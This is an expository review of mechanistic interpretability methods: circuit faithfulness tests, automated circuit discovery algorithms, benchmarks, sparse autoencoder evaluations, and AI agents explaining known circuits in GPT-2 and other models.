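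Li and Subramani also looked for task-specific components by removing only those that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. This worked for addition, where accuracy fell by 95%, compared with only 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, the removal reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

Reuse may be a strength of the models, which could have learned general operations that serve many tasks. But overlap alone doesn't show that two tasks share an interesting algorithm, because the shared components may be ones that every task needs. Researchers also have to measure the overlap with an unrelated task. Merullo and colleagues' result holds up reasonably well on this check, since IOI shared most of its heads with the coloured-objects task but few components with the greater-than task.

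### How far does this apply to hand-built circuits?

Chen, Bayat Makou, Li and their colleagues all used algorithms to select their circuits. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) instead tested six published circuits. Four came from trained models, and two came from small models whose weights were compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known.

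Three strict statistical tests check a circuit for equivalence, independence and minimality. For equivalence, the circuit should outscore the full model on about half the prompts, with 40% to 60% allowed. For independence, the scores of what remains of the model after the circuit is removed should be unrelated to the full model's scores. For minimality, removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing a useless edge added at random.

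| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Failing equivalence isn't necessarily serious, because a circuit that scored very slightly below the model on every prompt would fail. The IOI circuit's failure on independence matters more for uniqueness, because it means the rest of the model still carries task-related information, so there may be other routes to the answer. The failures on minimality were also substantial, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

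The circuits were still far better than chance. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside it. Researchers had found components that matter, even if the set wasn't complete and minimal. But none of these tests searched for a rival circuit or tried the circuit on another task.

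A hand-built study also provides evidence that a list of edges does not. Wang and colleagues looked at where each head attended while the whole model was running, what it wrote, and how changing it affected particular later heads. These observations would show that the three-edge circuit is a poor explanation, because head 10.7 normally pushes against the correct answer. Experiments like the one that separated name signals from position signals rule out other competing explanations.

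Interventions don't always rule out rival explanations. Two XOR algorithms both passed every intervention that Méloux and colleagues tried. A researcher who has found one convincing explanation also has little reason to look for another. Hand-built studies could address this by stating the best rival explanation and running an experiment for which the two lead to different predictions.

The results on specificity apply less directly to the IOI circuit because it leaves out the MLPs, which were the main source of overlap in Li and Subramani's circuits. But this also leaves the MLPs' role unexplained. The circuit's heads aren't exclusive to IOI, since similar heads also copy colours and capital cities. Removing the circuit's heads and testing the model on several unrelated tasks would be a simple way to measure how specific they are.

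### What a case study can still claim

Claims about individual components are the least affected if a circuit isn't unique. If Name Mover 9.9 attends to "Mary" and copies it, a second circuit elsewhere in the model doesn't make that false. The claim that a set of components is sufficient also holds without uniqueness, provided that the study reports how it ablated everything else. So does a prediction about the effect of changing a particular head, if experiments on the full model support it.

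A claim about the algorithm needs more evidence. It can still hold if researchers find other circuits that carry out the same steps with different components, as the copying circuits in Pythia seem to. Researchers can test whether the steps are the same by exchanging activations or by checking whether edges found under one condition help under another. If the steps differ, the study has described only one way the model could do the task.

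Claims that a component is necessary are weaker, because the model may have another way to do the task. To support such a claim, researchers have to remove the component from the full model and check that nothing else compensates. Whether a component serves only one task also matters to anyone who wants to edit the model, because changing a shared component could damage every task that uses it.

A circuit gives the weakest support for claims about what a model doesn't do. Suppose a circuit for judging loan applications contains no component that responds to the applicant's sex. The circuit might match the model's decisions almost perfectly, but the model could still use that information through components outside the circuit. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the applicant's sex in the input and see whether the full model's decisions change.

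## How much of the work can automated circuit discovery take over?

Researchers rarely repeat a hand-built study on other prompts or look for a rival circuit, because finding the first circuit takes so much work. They usually describe this effort in general terms instead of reporting hours. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that circuit analysis has typically taken substantial time and more than one researcher. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, says that the field has needed considerable manual effort even though it usually studies models smaller than the most capable ones.

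In a circuit case study, researchers choose a task and write prompts for it, find the components that matter, explain what each one does, and validate the result. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues described a similar workflow and automated the search for components and connections in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Later algorithms do this search with very little compute, but they help much less with the other three steps.

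### Testing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), copies what researchers had been doing by hand. The user supplies prompts for the task, a counterpart for each prompt in which the behaviour is absent, and a threshold called τ. For IOI, the counterparts are the three-name sentences. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Start with every edge in the model.
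2. Take the component nearest the output and choose one edge leading into it. Replace the value on that edge with its value on the counterpart prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions are now from the full model's, using KL divergence.
4. If the divergence has grown by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move back to the next component.

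If G is the full model, H the current circuit and H′ the same circuit without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge when

D(G, H′) − D(G, H) < τ

where D is the average KL divergence. For example, if the divergence rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and τ is 0.05, the edge goes. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Each test takes earlier deletions into account, which is an advantage over testing every edge separately in the intact model. It also means that the order of the tests can matter, and in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments it did.

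On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it. But ACDC recovered only 26% of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' translation of that circuit. Some of the 194 edges it missed may be unnecessary, because the translation connected every member of one group of components to every member of the next. Shi and colleagues found that about half of the greater-than circuit's edges could be removed with little effect, which also suggests that some are unnecessary.

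The result also depended on what ACDC was set to preserve. Across a range of thresholds, its agreement with the hand-built circuit scored 0.85 out of 1 when it was set to preserve all of the model's probabilities, but 0.46 when it used the task's own metric, as it did for the 68-edge result. Someone studying a new task has no published circuit for checking which setting works better.

On IOI, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It found the Negative Name Movers only at a much lower threshold, which also let in several heads the original study had not described. On the docstring task, ACDC added to the manual work by showing for the first time where head 1.0 connects to the other heads. Heimersheim and Janiak had included that head because it improved their circuit's performance.

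The IOI search took eight minutes on one graphics processor when it treated each head as a single unit. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours, but even this slow algorithm replaced a long series of manual experiments.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs roughly one run of the model for every edge. Larger models have more edges, and each run also costs more, so the method soon becomes impractical. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by estimating the effect of patching instead of measuring it. Let e be the value on an edge for the original prompt, e′ its value for the counterpart, and L the task score. The estimate is

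change in L ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

The last term is the slope, or how quickly the score changes as the edge's value starts to move. If the value moves from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated change is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. A single backward pass, the calculation used to train neural networks, gives the slope for every edge. The method then keeps the edges with the largest estimates, whether positive or negative.

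The estimates are crude because the slope may change along the way. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. Even so, the resulting circuits matched the published ones better than ACDC's did on two of three tasks. A method can misjudge the size of most effects and still rank many of the right edges near the top. Syed and colleagues suggested using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. On the docstring task, this combination did better than attribution patching alone.

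A flat slope causes a more serious error. Suppose the score rises with a component's activation until the activation reaches 1, and then levels off. The activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterpart, so patching it lowers the score by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimated effect of zero.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the slope at several points between the two prompts:

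score = (e′ − e) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here gₖ is the slope after k of m equal steps from the counterpart's input to the original input. With five steps, the slopes in the example above are taken at activations of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying by the change in activation, −2, gives −0.8, close to the true effect of −1. The method blends the two prompts at the model's input, so the same five runs provide the slopes for every edge.

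EAP-IG's averaging made a large difference on some tasks. For subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet are", simple attribution patching gave a low score to an essential edge, the one from the input to the first MLP. Its circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained no connected path, and it found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On IOI, though, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

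For one batch of prompts on GPT-2 small, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Approximate number of model runs |
|---|---|
| ACDC, or patching each edge separately | 32,000 forward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 5 times as many as attribution patching |

In practice the difference is smaller, because every method has some fixed overhead. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) reports timings for all three on IOI. Including the time to evaluate the circuit, attribution patching took 66 seconds, EAP-IG 87 seconds and ACDC 55 minutes.

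### Comparing the search methods

Researchers used to test circuit discovery methods on different tasks and score them in different ways. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in April 2025, provides a common test. One of its two tracks covers circuits, and the other covers where a model represents a particular concept, such as the digit it carries in an addition.

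The circuit track has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. Mueller and colleagues chose the last two because researchers had hardly studied them. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The benchmark tests each model only on tasks that suit it. It also fixes the counterpart prompts and keeps some test data private. For IOI, the private sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones.

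A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model. CMD, the circuit–model distance, rewards circuits that match the model, so 0 is the best score. These are some of the CMD scores from the benchmark's release:

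| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Colour questions, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, averaging at every layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | – | – | – | – |

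EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark, but the leading methods scored much closer to each other than to random edges. Patching each edge was too slow for the larger models, and it wasn't always more accurate. On IOI in Qwen it scored 0.49, against 0.03 for EAP-IG, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it because it needs so much compute. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

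These methods can get near-perfect scores without finding small, faithful circuits. Both scores weight every proportion of edges equally, so circuits that keep more than 10% of the model's edges account for nine-tenths of the range. In GPT-2 small, 10% is about 3,200 edges, far too many for a person to explain. If two methods differed only on circuits with up to 1% of the edges, where one was perfectly faithful and the other recovered nothing, their CMD scores would differ by little more than 0.01. A researcher who plans to explain a circuit by hand should look at faithfulness at the size they intend to study, not at the overall score.

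### Can a program learn where to search?

All of these algorithms start from scratch on each new task. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) tried to train a program that could apply what it learned on one task to another. The program chooses attention heads in GPT-2 small to ablate. Its reward is the fall in the task's logit difference minus the increase in prediction error on ordinary English text. The penalty for prediction error discourages it from choosing heads that the model needs for text in general. It trained on IOI and on repeated sequences, choosing up to 50 heads in each round.

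On both tasks, the best head the program found in a round was about as good as the best of all 144. But testing all 144 heads takes only 144 ablations, while training the program took 200,000. Training a program to search can save time only if what it learns also works on new tasks or much larger models.

The evidence that the program works on new tasks is weak. On a docstring task it wasn't trained on, and with no hint about which known task this resembled, it scored 1.47, compared with 1.40 for random choice and a best possible score of about 2.18. Its score rose to 2.10 when it could test five candidates before each choice. But 50 choices with five candidates each allow up to 250 tests, more than an exhaustive search needs. The random baseline has the same score in both conditions, so it apparently didn't get the extra tests. Telling the program to treat the task like a repeated sequence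 raised its score from 1.47 to 2.18 without extra candidates, but then a person has to recognize the similarity.

The program's results on IOI also show how much depends on the search criterion. Its top ten heads included three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but none of the three Name Movers. Name Mover 9.6 ranked 138th out of 144 by this criterion because of the backup heads. Khadka accepts that the method finds single-head bottlenecks rather than whole circuits.

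### Preparing the task

The search algorithms can run only after someone has prepared the task, which can be slow work. Attribution patching compares activations position by position, so each prompt needs a counterpart with the same number of tokens and a different answer. The well-known tasks come with such pairs, but researchers have to write them for most other data.

CircuitKIT, a library that Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs introduced in July 2026, automates part of this. It includes thirteen discovery algorithms, although seven have been tested only on IOI in GPT-2 small. A user can provide a spreadsheet and a template for turning each row into a prompt. The software can then create counterparts, for example by swapping one person's name for another's, and discard pairs whose lengths don't match. Two of the algorithms don't need counterparts. Before the search begins, the software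 checks whether the model answers the prompts correctly often enough for a circuit to be worth looking for.

Seth and colleagues tried this on 334 rows of data about refusing harmful requests, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The software kept 265 pairs of prompts, then found and evaluated a circuit in four and a half minutes. When the components outside the circuit took their values from the counterpart prompts, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When the researchers set those components to zero instead, the circuit leaned towards complying with harmful requests, more strongly than the full model does with harmless ones.

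The speed is impressive, but the result explains little about how the model refuses. The circuit contained 256 of the model's 364 components, or 70%, so it hardly narrowed the search. A researcher would also need further experiments to determine whether the reversal reveals something about refusal or is only a side effect of setting so much of the model to zero, because the software can't distinguish the two.

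Researchers also still have to decide which behaviour is worth studying. Software can check that a dataset has matching prompts and clear answers, but these are the properties that already drew researchers to convenient tasks. Making such tasks easier to set up will produce more circuits without making the choice of tasks more representative. More ambitiously, Sharkey and colleagues suggest learning from the model itself how its behaviour divides into tasks, instead of starting with categories people have chosen.

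### Explaining what the search finds

An automated search might show that head 8.6 feeds into the queries of head 9.9, but not what information passes between them or why the model needs it. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which used automated methods on a language model with a different architecture, calls this the major downside of these methods.

According to Sharkey and colleagues, circuit discovery is fairly standard until researchers have to explain the components, at which point they rely on intuition. They guess what a head does, design an experiment to test the guess, and revise it until they are satisfied. Papers usually leave out the failed guesses, which makes the process harder to automate because neither a new researcher nor a program has many complete examples to learn from. AI agents can now draft explanations of a circuit's components,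 but even fluent explanations still need testing.

A case study of a much larger model had already shown that researchers can find the components behind a behavior without being able to fully explain them. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues examined how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Existing techniques worked at that size and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that produced the letter. Some heads relied partly on an answer's place in the list, such as second or third, but this explained only part of what the heads did when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels.

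An automated search can also miss details a researcher needs because of how it divides up the model. In the docstring circuit, head 1.4 has different functions at two token positions. ACDC treated the head as one unit across all positions to save time, so its output couldn't show this. Searching each position separately would have shown that the head matters at both, but not that it does something different at each.

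Validation is easier to automate when the claim is about a list of components. Software can calculate faithfulness at many circuit sizes, repeat the search on new samples and compare the circuit with random ones. CircuitKIT can run six kinds of check with a single command. Completeness is harder to test because it requires removing many combinations of components. Hanna and colleagues wanted to show that their circuits were complete, but they considered the test too demanding and didn't know which combinations it made sense to remove. Testing an explanation requires something different, such as the sentences Wang and colleagues wrote to separate name signals from position signals.

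Fully automating the current procedure would produce more circuits faster, but not necessarily better explanations. Sharkey and colleagues argue that the explanations still wouldn't be satisfactory, because the automated version would inherit the procedure's faults. One fault is that it uses whole heads and MLPs as units, even though many of them do several unrelated things.

### Is a list of edges a finding?

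A list of a circuit's components can answer some questions even if nobody has explained what each one does. Hanna and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small for nine tasks and tested each circuit on the other tasks, which would have been a huge project by hand. The circuit for naming a country from its capital also worked well for naming the capital from the country, and vice versa. This is good evidence that the model uses similar mechanisms in both directions.

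The same experiment shows why testing circuits matters more than listing their components. The capital-to-country circuit and the circuit for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had a component overlap of 58%. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Comparing the component lists would not have revealed this difference, which may exist partly because the category circuit was much larger.

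Even without an explanation, a list could also be useful for engineering, but the evidence so far is mixed. Seth and colleagues used circuit scores to decide which 30% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to remove. With scores from one algorithm, the smaller model kept 98.6% of the original's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but with EAP-IG it kept only 57.1%. A standard method that doesn't look for circuits did better than either, with accuracy slightly above the original model's. The researchers also found that retraining only the parts of a model in a circuit worked no better on average than retraining randomly chosen parts of the same size.

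For someone who wants to know how a model does a task, the list of edges is mainly a starting point. Researchers used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small chooses between pronouns such as "he" and "she". The search identified unexpected token positions, and the researchers then checked that information really did pass through them when the model ran normally. This follow-up experiment allowed them to make a claim about how the model works. By itself, a list of edges supports a claim about which components matter under a particular test. That is a finding if the components do better than random ones and the result holds on new prompts, but it doesn't yet explain how the model does the task.

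## Can published circuits serve as the known answer for testing other methods?

Algorithms that select edges and AI agents that write explanations are useful only if researchers can tell when they are right. Researchers can check them by running them on a behaviour that somebody has already explained and comparing the answers. Making this check possible is the second main defence of hand-built case studies, after the concepts they have produced. But a published circuit is itself a hypothesis, and the IOI circuit leaves out parts of the model that matter. Whether this invalidates a test depends on what researchers are testing.

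### Scoring discovery algorithms

Conmy and colleagues tested how well circuit discovery algorithms separate the edges in a published circuit from the model's other edges. The true positive rate is the share of the circuit's edges that the algorithm keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of the other edges that it keeps. A more lenient threshold raises both rates, so the researchers plotted one against the other over many thresholds and used the area under the curve as the score. Perfect separation scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. ACDC's agreement scores of 0.85 and 0.46 on the greater-than circuit were calculated this way.

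A method can score well and still include many wrong edges, because a circuit contains only a small share of the model's edges. The reference circuit for IOI has 1,041 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. An algorithm that kept all 1,041 and another 310 from outside the circuit would have a false positive rate of only 1%, but nearly a quarter of the edges it kept would be wrong.

Those extra edges might also belong in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues warn that their reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones, which limits what the scores can show.

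A small made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that ten heads really produce a behaviour. The published circuit has eight heads, of which six are among the ten and two are mistakes. Algorithm A finds exactly the ten real heads, while algorithm B returns exactly the published eight. Precision is the share of an algorithm's heads that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the algorithm finds:

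| | Precision against the published circuit | Recall against the published circuit | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 60% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Algorithm B | 100% | 100% | 75% | 60% |

If a published circuit contains mistakes, an algorithm that repeats them will get a perfect score, while one that finds the real circuit will score lower. This could easily happen with ACDC, because it automates the patching experiments that researchers used to do by hand and may make the same mistakes.

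Conmy and colleagues therefore added a test that needs no published circuit. They measured how closely circuits of different sizes matched the model's predictions on the task of continuing a repeated sequence. They also ran the algorithms on reset networks, which should contain no trained circuit. All the algorithms matched the trained networks much better than the reset ones. But two older methods could also improve their match to a reset network when they ablated with zeros, which suggests that these methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Mueller and colleagues' later benchmark also scores circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap with a published answer.

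### Testing sparse autoencoders

Published circuits have been more useful for testing sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. But nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so there is usually no list of correct concepts to check the dictionary against.

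*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a list of sentence attributes from the IOI study by Wang and colleagues. According to that study, the circuit's behaviour depends on three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first.

Before using these attributes as a reference, Makelov and colleagues checked that they described the model's activations well. They built a dictionary directly from the attributes. For example, the feature for Mary as the indirect object is

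u(Mary) = (average activation when the indirect object is Mary) − (average activation over all sentences)

They subtracted u(Mary) from an activation and added u(Alice) to make the model treat Alice as the indirect object. They compared the model's prediction after this edit with its prediction after ordinary patching from a sentence about Alice. For the indirect object and the order of the names, the two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time at every stage of the circuit they tested. Edits to the subject's name were less informative, because leaving the activation unedited often gave the same prediction as patching.

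The sparse autoencoders did worse. In those trained only on IOI sentences, swapping up to six features could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. In those trained on ordinary web text, it often took 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect. These autoencoders gave about as much control as a version trained on IOI sentences with random directions fixed as its features. Many of their features were still easy to interpret and matched what Wang and colleagues had said about each head, so an autoencoder can have interpretable features without giving much control over the model.

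Knowing what to look for from the IOI study also exposed a fault in the autoencoders that would otherwise have been hard to notice. The queries of Name Mover 10.0 carry both names, and removing either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the autoencoders learned features for many individual indirect objects but for few subjects. Makelov and colleagues noticed that the signals for indirect objects were slightly larger, and when they shrank those signals, the autoencoders learned more features for subjects.

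This is a better use of a case study than scoring a list of edges, because the researchers tested the reference before relying on it. But it still favours concepts that people chose. For instance, none of the three attributes describes the object being given, although Zhang and colleagues later found that the object affects the model's mistakes. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders thoroughly, so the results are better evidence for the test than against sparse autoencoders in general.

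### Models built to contain a known circuit

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about published circuits by building a model whose circuit they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed for the operations transformers can perform.

One such program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are x, the same task as Miller and colleagues' tiny compiled model. For the input a, x, b, x, the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP in the first layer writes 1 at each x and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head in the next layer averages these numbers over all the positions so far. Because the compiler built this mechanism into the model, nobody has to infer it from experiments.

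Compiled models are very unlike ordinary ones, though. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), their attention is always "hard", meaning a head either selects a position or ignores it. They also often have more layers than they need.

These differences can make a test misleading. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two compiled models. It did poorly when the replacement values came from other inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold when they were zeros. This doesn't mean zeros are the best choice in a language model, where unused components rarely output zero.

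Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, tried to make the models more realistic without losing the known answer. Their benchmark has 86 small transformers, of which 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They trained new networks to follow each circuit, penalizing three kinds of error:

- The network gives the wrong answer on an ordinary input.
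- The researchers replace one step of the program with its value on another input, and make the same replacement in the matching component of the network, but the two outputs differ.
- The researchers replace a component outside the intended circuit, and the answer changes.

An existing training method already covered the first two. Gupta and colleagues added the third because networks trained without it often used components that were supposed to be idle.

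The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network, and ACDC also behaves more like it does on ordinary models. But the models are tiny, and each does only one task. The IOI version has six layers with four heads each, and doesn't have to predict general text. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on the benchmark because the models have too few features for the results to mean much. GPT-2 small is better for that test because its many other abilities share the same limited capacity, even though its circuits are less certain.

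The known answers aren't completely certain either. Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the intended circuits had an effect when they ablated components by replacing activations with averages, but some components outside the circuits also had an effect when they used zeros. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

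Changing the reference circuits can change which algorithm looks best. Conmy and colleagues had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. On 16 of the new models, ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). Attribution patching had beaten ACDC on two of three published circuits but did badly on the new models, while EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC.

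The disagreement may be partly due to the new models, not just the published circuits. The new models have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they passed every check perfectly, and attribution patching relies on gradients. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on such simple models won't be faithful on large ones. But if the method fails because of how the simple models were made, it could still be faithful on large ones.

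### Can AI agents explain a published circuit?

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues asked an AI agent to explain the components of known circuits, then graded its explanations against the published ones. They used six circuit analyses: IOI in GPT-2 small, IOI in Pythia-160M, greater-than, acronyms, coloured objects, and tracking which object is in which box in Llama-7B. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components.

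The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and the list of components. It studied one component at a time, and in each round it looked at the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and asked for new experiments. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, and see which tokens a component's output favoured. On average it used 4.5 rounds and 14.2 calls to these tools per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, and GPT-5 judged which published description each explanation matched best.

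For comparison, the researchers also gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass. Both systems did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the human analyses. The agent had no consistent advantage over the single pass, even though it could design its own experiments.

That could mean that the extra experiments are useless, or that the test doesn't reward them. The agent often designed sensible checks. For example, when studying Name Mover 9.9, it tried sentences about companies instead of people and concluded that the head responds only to human names. A score based on matching the published description gives no credit for such checks.

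The agent's conclusion about head 9.9 also shows a limit of studying heads separately. The agent said that the head identifies whichever person isn't performing the action, but in the IOI circuit that selection depends on the S-Inhibition Heads. The agent's tools didn't include path patching, so it couldn't directly separate the head's own contribution from that of the heads that influence it.

Some disagreements turned out to be problems with the published answers. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. It may still do this often enough to matter for IOI, but the label is at best incomplete. A judge that relied on the label could penalize the agent for giving a more accurate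 answer.

The boxes study had a similar problem. It described 40 heads as fetching the correct object, so each head should attend to that object and make the model more likely to name it. Haklay and colleagues tested the heads on 500 examples and found that several didn't fit that description. Such a label may describe a group fairly well and still be wrong about some of its members.

### When the model has read the paper

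A language model may also have memorized the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the correct Name Movers, S-Inhibition Heads and induction heads by number. It made a few mistakes elsewhere, such as adding two heads to the Duplicate Token class. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

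This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms. Its answers were also imperfect, so a mediocre score doesn't rule out memorization. On the boxes task, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit but still guessed an algorithm broadly similar to it. Because so few tasks and types of head are well studied, a good guess can be mistaken for a discovery.

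To find out whether the systems were using the evidence at all, the researchers scrambled it. They mixed each real result with a randomly rearranged version:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

The system receives the real results at α = 0 and only scrambled ones at α = 1. Its performance on IOI fell substantially once α was above 0.7. If the system were reciting the paper, scrambling should hardly affect it, so memory can't fully explain its performance.

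Below that level, performance hardly changed, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives Mary 0.8 of its attention, and scrambling moves that share to a random word. At α = 0.5, Mary still has at least 0.4. The random word has a similar share, but it changes from prompt to prompt, while the correct name consistently stands out. A system could therefore recover the pattern from the scrambled data, but it could also fill the gaps from memory, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

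### Grouping heads without a published answer

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't use published explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. They made two separate exchanges for each pair of heads, one of the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and one of the value and output weights, which determine what it writes. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

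distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (d_attend + d_write)

where each d measures how far the exchange moves the model's next-token probabilities from the original ones.

They then scored each way of grouping the heads. Let a be a head's average distance from the others in its group, and b its average distance from the nearest other group. Its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, for example, the score is 0.6. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages for five of the six circuits:

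| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored far above random groups on every circuit, which is independent evidence that researchers had noticed real similarities between heads. They also scored at least as well as the average result from either AI system, although the coloured-objects groups were no better than those from the single pass.

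The measure can check which heads belong together, but not whether their descriptions are correct. An agent that put all three Name Movers in one group but called them punctuation heads would get the same score as one that labeled them correctly. A higher score also doesn't always mean a closer match to the published groups. Across repeated runs, the two tended to go together on four of the circuits, but there was almost no relationship for IOI in Pythia.

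### Agents on unfamiliar circuits

Testing agents on less familiar circuits makes memorization less likely. For this reason, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) left out IOI and used 84 of the models from Gupta and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers used the original programs to write a correct description of each of the 163 components.

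Their agent, HYVE, receives the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. It observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the hypothesis fails, the agent can try again, up to three times in all. It then describes the component, assigns it one of five general roles, and infers what the whole model does. Khan and colleagues tested it with four language models:

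| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct general role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, so always choosing it would score 44%. Qwen chose the right role for two-thirds of the components but wrote poor descriptions, which shows that a correct label doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

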